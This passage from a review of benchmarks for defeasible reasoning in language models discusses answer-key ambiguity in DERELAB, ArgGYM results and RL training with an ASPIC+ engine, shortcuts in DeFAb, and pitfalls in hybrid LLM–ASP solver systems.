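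They then qualified this finding by putting the second question first for six models, not including GPT-5-mini. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at labelling defeating updates fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy without extended thinking fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. These models' correct labels had therefore depended partly on answering the main question first. The gap between supporting and defeating updates stayed about the same or grew in all six models.

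### "No" or "unknown"?

The size of the gap depends on which answer counts as right. Learning that the Kitylu is not cubic removes the only reason to think it is heavy, but gives no reason to think it isn't. Reiter's logic and Pollock's theory then leave open whether it is heavy, so the natural answer is "unknown".

Sadhu and colleagues base their answer key on the inheritance theory of Horty, Thomason and Touretzky. They describe a blocked conclusion as defeated, which makes the right answer "no". However, the algorithm in their appendix gives "unknown" for whether the Kitylu is heavy, because it marks "cubic" as false and then finds no remaining reason for or against "heavy". It gives "no" only if something counts directly against the conclusion, such as a statement that the Kitylu is not heavy.

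The models' instructions also differ between the two kinds of conversation. For hierarchies, they tell the model to answer "no" if something explicitly blocks inheritance. For chains of defaults, they don't explain when to answer "no" and when to answer "unknown". The stated question is whether the information supports the hypothesis, and "no" is a fair answer to that. But a model that takes the question to be whether the Kitylu is heavy should answer "unknown".

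GPT-5-mini's results fit this explanation. It answered 99.7% of defeating updates correctly when the instructions defined "no", and 20.3% when they did not. In the conversations without a definition, it kept its first answer to the end in only 2% of the cases where the right answer had changed, which would be unlikely if it had kept saying "yes". Many of its apparent failures to revise were therefore probably "unknown" answers, although Sadhu and colleagues do not give the breakdown needed to check this.

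The choice of answer key could make a large difference. GPT-5-mini's score would rise from 20.3% to 79.7% under a key that required "unknown" if all its wrong answers were "unknown" and every defeating update broke an earlier link in the chain, as in the Kitylu example.

This does not explain the whole result. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B without extended thinking kept their first answers in 43% and 48% of the cases where the right answer changed, so they seem to have resisted some updates. With extended thinking, Qwen3-32B gave the intended answer to most defeating updates under the same vague instructions.

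### Arguments with many parts

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, September 2026) avoids some of this vagueness by using symbols and a fully specified theory. Each problem consists of premises, rules and priorities, and ASPIC+ determines which claims stand. The 1,440 problems are divided equally among twelve tasks. In six tasks, the model has to represent or analyse a set of arguments, for example by working out which claims stand or why one fails. In the other six, it has to change the theory to produce a given result.

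For the elephant at the zoo, an analysis task might be to say which claims about its colour survive, and a construction task might be to add a premise or rule that defeats the keeper's argument. A symbolic engine applies the model's proposed change and recomputes the result, so many different answers can be correct. Deveci and colleagues checked the engine against a separately written one, and their verdicts matched in all 11,400 comparisons.

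Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, getting 82.4% of the problems completely right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 62.9%, and none of the other 16 models solved more than 45%. Scores fell as the problems came to involve longer chains and more interacting arguments. Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from 88.1% on the first five levels to 76.5% on the last five, and Qwen3.5-27B dropped from 58.8% to 26.2%.

Many of the wrong answers were nearly right. When Qwen3.5-27B had to give the status of several claims, its partial-credit score fell from 95.1% in the first five levels to 84.5% in the last five, while the share of problems it got completely right fell from 72.5% to 10.0%. Errors were more common on claims with long derivations and on claims that the theory leaves undecided. A nearly right answer may be good enough for some uses, but in a legal case a single misjudged argument may be the one that decides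 the outcome.

Even with a precise theory, the scoring rules affect the results. In one task, the model has to add something that justifies the opposite of a given claim. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 86.7% to 60.0% in a second version that also lets the model add strict rules, even though the extra option should make the task easier. An answer counts only if it is at most twice as long as the shortest known one. Strict rules often allow a shorter solution, so some answers that would have passed in the first version are too long in the second.

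Many models also did better on problems that use the last-link principle than on those that use weakest-link. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.9% on the first set and 71.8% on the second. But the two sets contain different problems, so the principle may not be the cause. Deveci and colleagues changed only the principle in a small test of one task with Qwen3.5-4B. Switching weakest-link problems to last-link raised the model's score by ten points, while the reverse change lowered it by about three, which could be chance.

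Neither this study nor *DERELAB* included the strongest public models of late 2026. Deveci and colleagues did not test any Claude models or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, so other language models could score higher than 82.4%, the best result among those they tried.

### Training with a symbolic engine

Deveci and colleagues also used their answer-checking engine to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, by reinforcement learning. The model tries each newly generated problem several times, the engine scores each attempt, and the training makes the better attempts more likely. After training, the model answers without the engine.

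Training raised the share of problems the model solved completely from 20.4% to 53.3% on 1,440 held-out problems, and from 6.2% to 38.4% on levels harder than any in its training. Most of the gain came from construction tasks, where success rose from 24.4% to 80.0%. Success on analysis tasks rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%. Finding a change that works (construction) and judging what already follows (analysis) therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

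Training did not teach the model to set priorities between premises under the weakest-link principle, because the model almost never solved these problems by chance. Only one of 2,480 attempts during training earned a reward, and the trained model solved none of the problems.

The effect on other tests was much smaller:

| Test | What it covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoardgameQA | Conflicting rules with stated priorities | 92.8% | 93.9% |
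| LogicNMR | Explicit default rules and updates | 94.1% | 95.5% |
| δ-NLI | Whether new evidence strengthens or weakens a conclusion | 82.4% | 84.4% |
| DEFREASING | Properties that a subclass inherits by default | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Belief-R | Revising a conclusion after new evidence | 49.9% | 49.6% |

The first two tests state their rules and exceptions explicitly, as *ArgGYM* does, but the model already did so well on them that it had little room to improve. The Belief-R result is more worrying, because the model almost never revised an earlier conclusion when new evidence called for it, either before or after training. On LogicBench, another test of logical reasoning, accuracy fell by 6.7 points on questions about one kind of exception and by 6.3 points on questions about priorities.

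One explanation for the weak transfer is that the model learned to manipulate ASPIC+ theories rather than to reason with exceptions in general. Another is that the tests measure different things. Across twelve set-ups, models that did well on *ArgGYM* also tended to do well on δ-NLI (rank correlation 0.82) but not on DEFREASING (−0.38). The training experiment used one model and one run, which is too little to tell which explanation is right. It does show that training with an explicit logic can improve a model, even if the logic isn't run alongside the model afterwards.

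### Newer models and a shortcut

Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026) tested more recent models on *DeFAb*, a test built from a database of what genes do. In its October version, a model has to repair a small theory by adding a missing fact, a missing rule or an exception. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 336 problems under both prompt styles tested.

However, simple symbolic programs also solved all 336 problems, with the help of a shortcut. Suppose a theory implies that every bird flies, and someone observes a penguin that does not. A model can repair the theory by making an exception for that one penguin, but the theory will still wrongly predict that other penguins fly. The test accepts this repair because it corrects the prediction about the observed penguin and leaves all other predictions unchanged. Only 36 of the problems involve exceptions, so a perfect score is weak evidence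 that a model can find the right exception.

The lower scores are even weaker evidence about reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 133 problems with one prompt style and all 336 with the other, and every failed answer broke the rules for its form. Six models gave 4,032 answers, of which 1,054 failed. Of these, 652 did not have the required form, 366 ran into the length limit, and only 36 were well-formed but did not solve the problem.

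Cooper and colleagues are developing a harder version in which the exception must cover all the penguins and no other birds. They also plan to compare a model trained on repairs that pass the test with one trained on repairs that fail it.

*ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests the scope of the exceptions that models make to a default. Given several small worlds, the model must write a rule that defines which things are abnormal, in McCarthy's sense. The rule must make the default consistent with the facts while treating as few things as possible as exceptions. Among the models that usually produced valid rules, even the strongest made about 1 to 1.5 unnecessary exceptions per world. GPT-5.4 came closer to the minimum, but its rules were longer and more often invalid.

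The newer tests do not share a theory either. In *DeFAb*, blocking a prediction does not establish its opposite, so a theory that no longer implies that a penguin flies need not imply that it doesn't. Sadhu and colleagues describe the reverse convention. The logics can also disagree about positive conclusions. *DeFAb* uses a version of defeasible logic that blocks ambiguity, and so implies that Dixon, the Quaker Republican from Chicago, owns a gun. Most of the tasks in *ArgGYM* use Dung's grounded set, which does not settle whether he does. A model could answer perfectly under one theory and fail under the other, so a score measures agreement with a particular theory unless the theories agree on the problems.

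### Leaving the conflicts to an engine

A model can translate the text into a formal language and leave a symbolic engine to resolve conflicts, instead of learning to resolve them itself. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes an answer set program, a solver runs it, and the model uses the solver's feedback to correct the program. The model also gets a short guide to the programming language. Across several sets of problems, the system improved on the same sort of model working alone by 52% on average, with large gains on problems about defaults and exceptions. The figure is relative, so it could mean a rise from 50% to 76%.

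LLM-ASPIC+, a system by Fang and colleagues, combines a language model with ASPIC+. According to Deveci and colleagues, the language model identifies the relevant facts and does some of the reasoning, and the ASPIC+ component resolves the conflicts. Fang and colleagues tested the system on *BoardgameQA* (2023), a set of invented board-game situations with conflicting rules and stated priorities between them. The text omits some of the necessary knowledge, which the language model has to supply because a symbolic engine can use only the information it is given.

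These results show that an engine can help, but a model may not need one. Qwen3.5-4B scored 92.8% on BoardgameQA without an engine, before any training on *ArgGYM*. The case for an engine is stronger for long and complicated arguments, because an engine applies the same rules correctly however many arguments interact, whereas most of the models that Deveci and colleagues tested became much less reliable.

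The weak point of a hybrid is the translation. Suppose a model reads "birds fly" as a strict generalisation, as many of the older models seemed to do, and writes

flies(X) ← bird(X).

If the text also describes Tweety as a bird that does not fly, the program is inconsistent and has no stable model. The solver reports this, and the language model can add an exception clause. But if the text mentions no flightless bird, the solver reports no error.

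Other mistakes never cause a contradiction. Suppose the text says that birds fly unless they are injured. A model might write the exception as ¬injured(X) instead of not injured(X). The rules for the bus at the railway crossing involve the same choice of negation. The program still runs, but it does not conclude that Tweety flies when nobody has said anything about injuries. The solver reports no error, because both rules are legitimate and only the text shows which one its writer meant. To catch this mistake, someone has to compare the rule with the text, as lawyers and programmers do when they write Catala code together.
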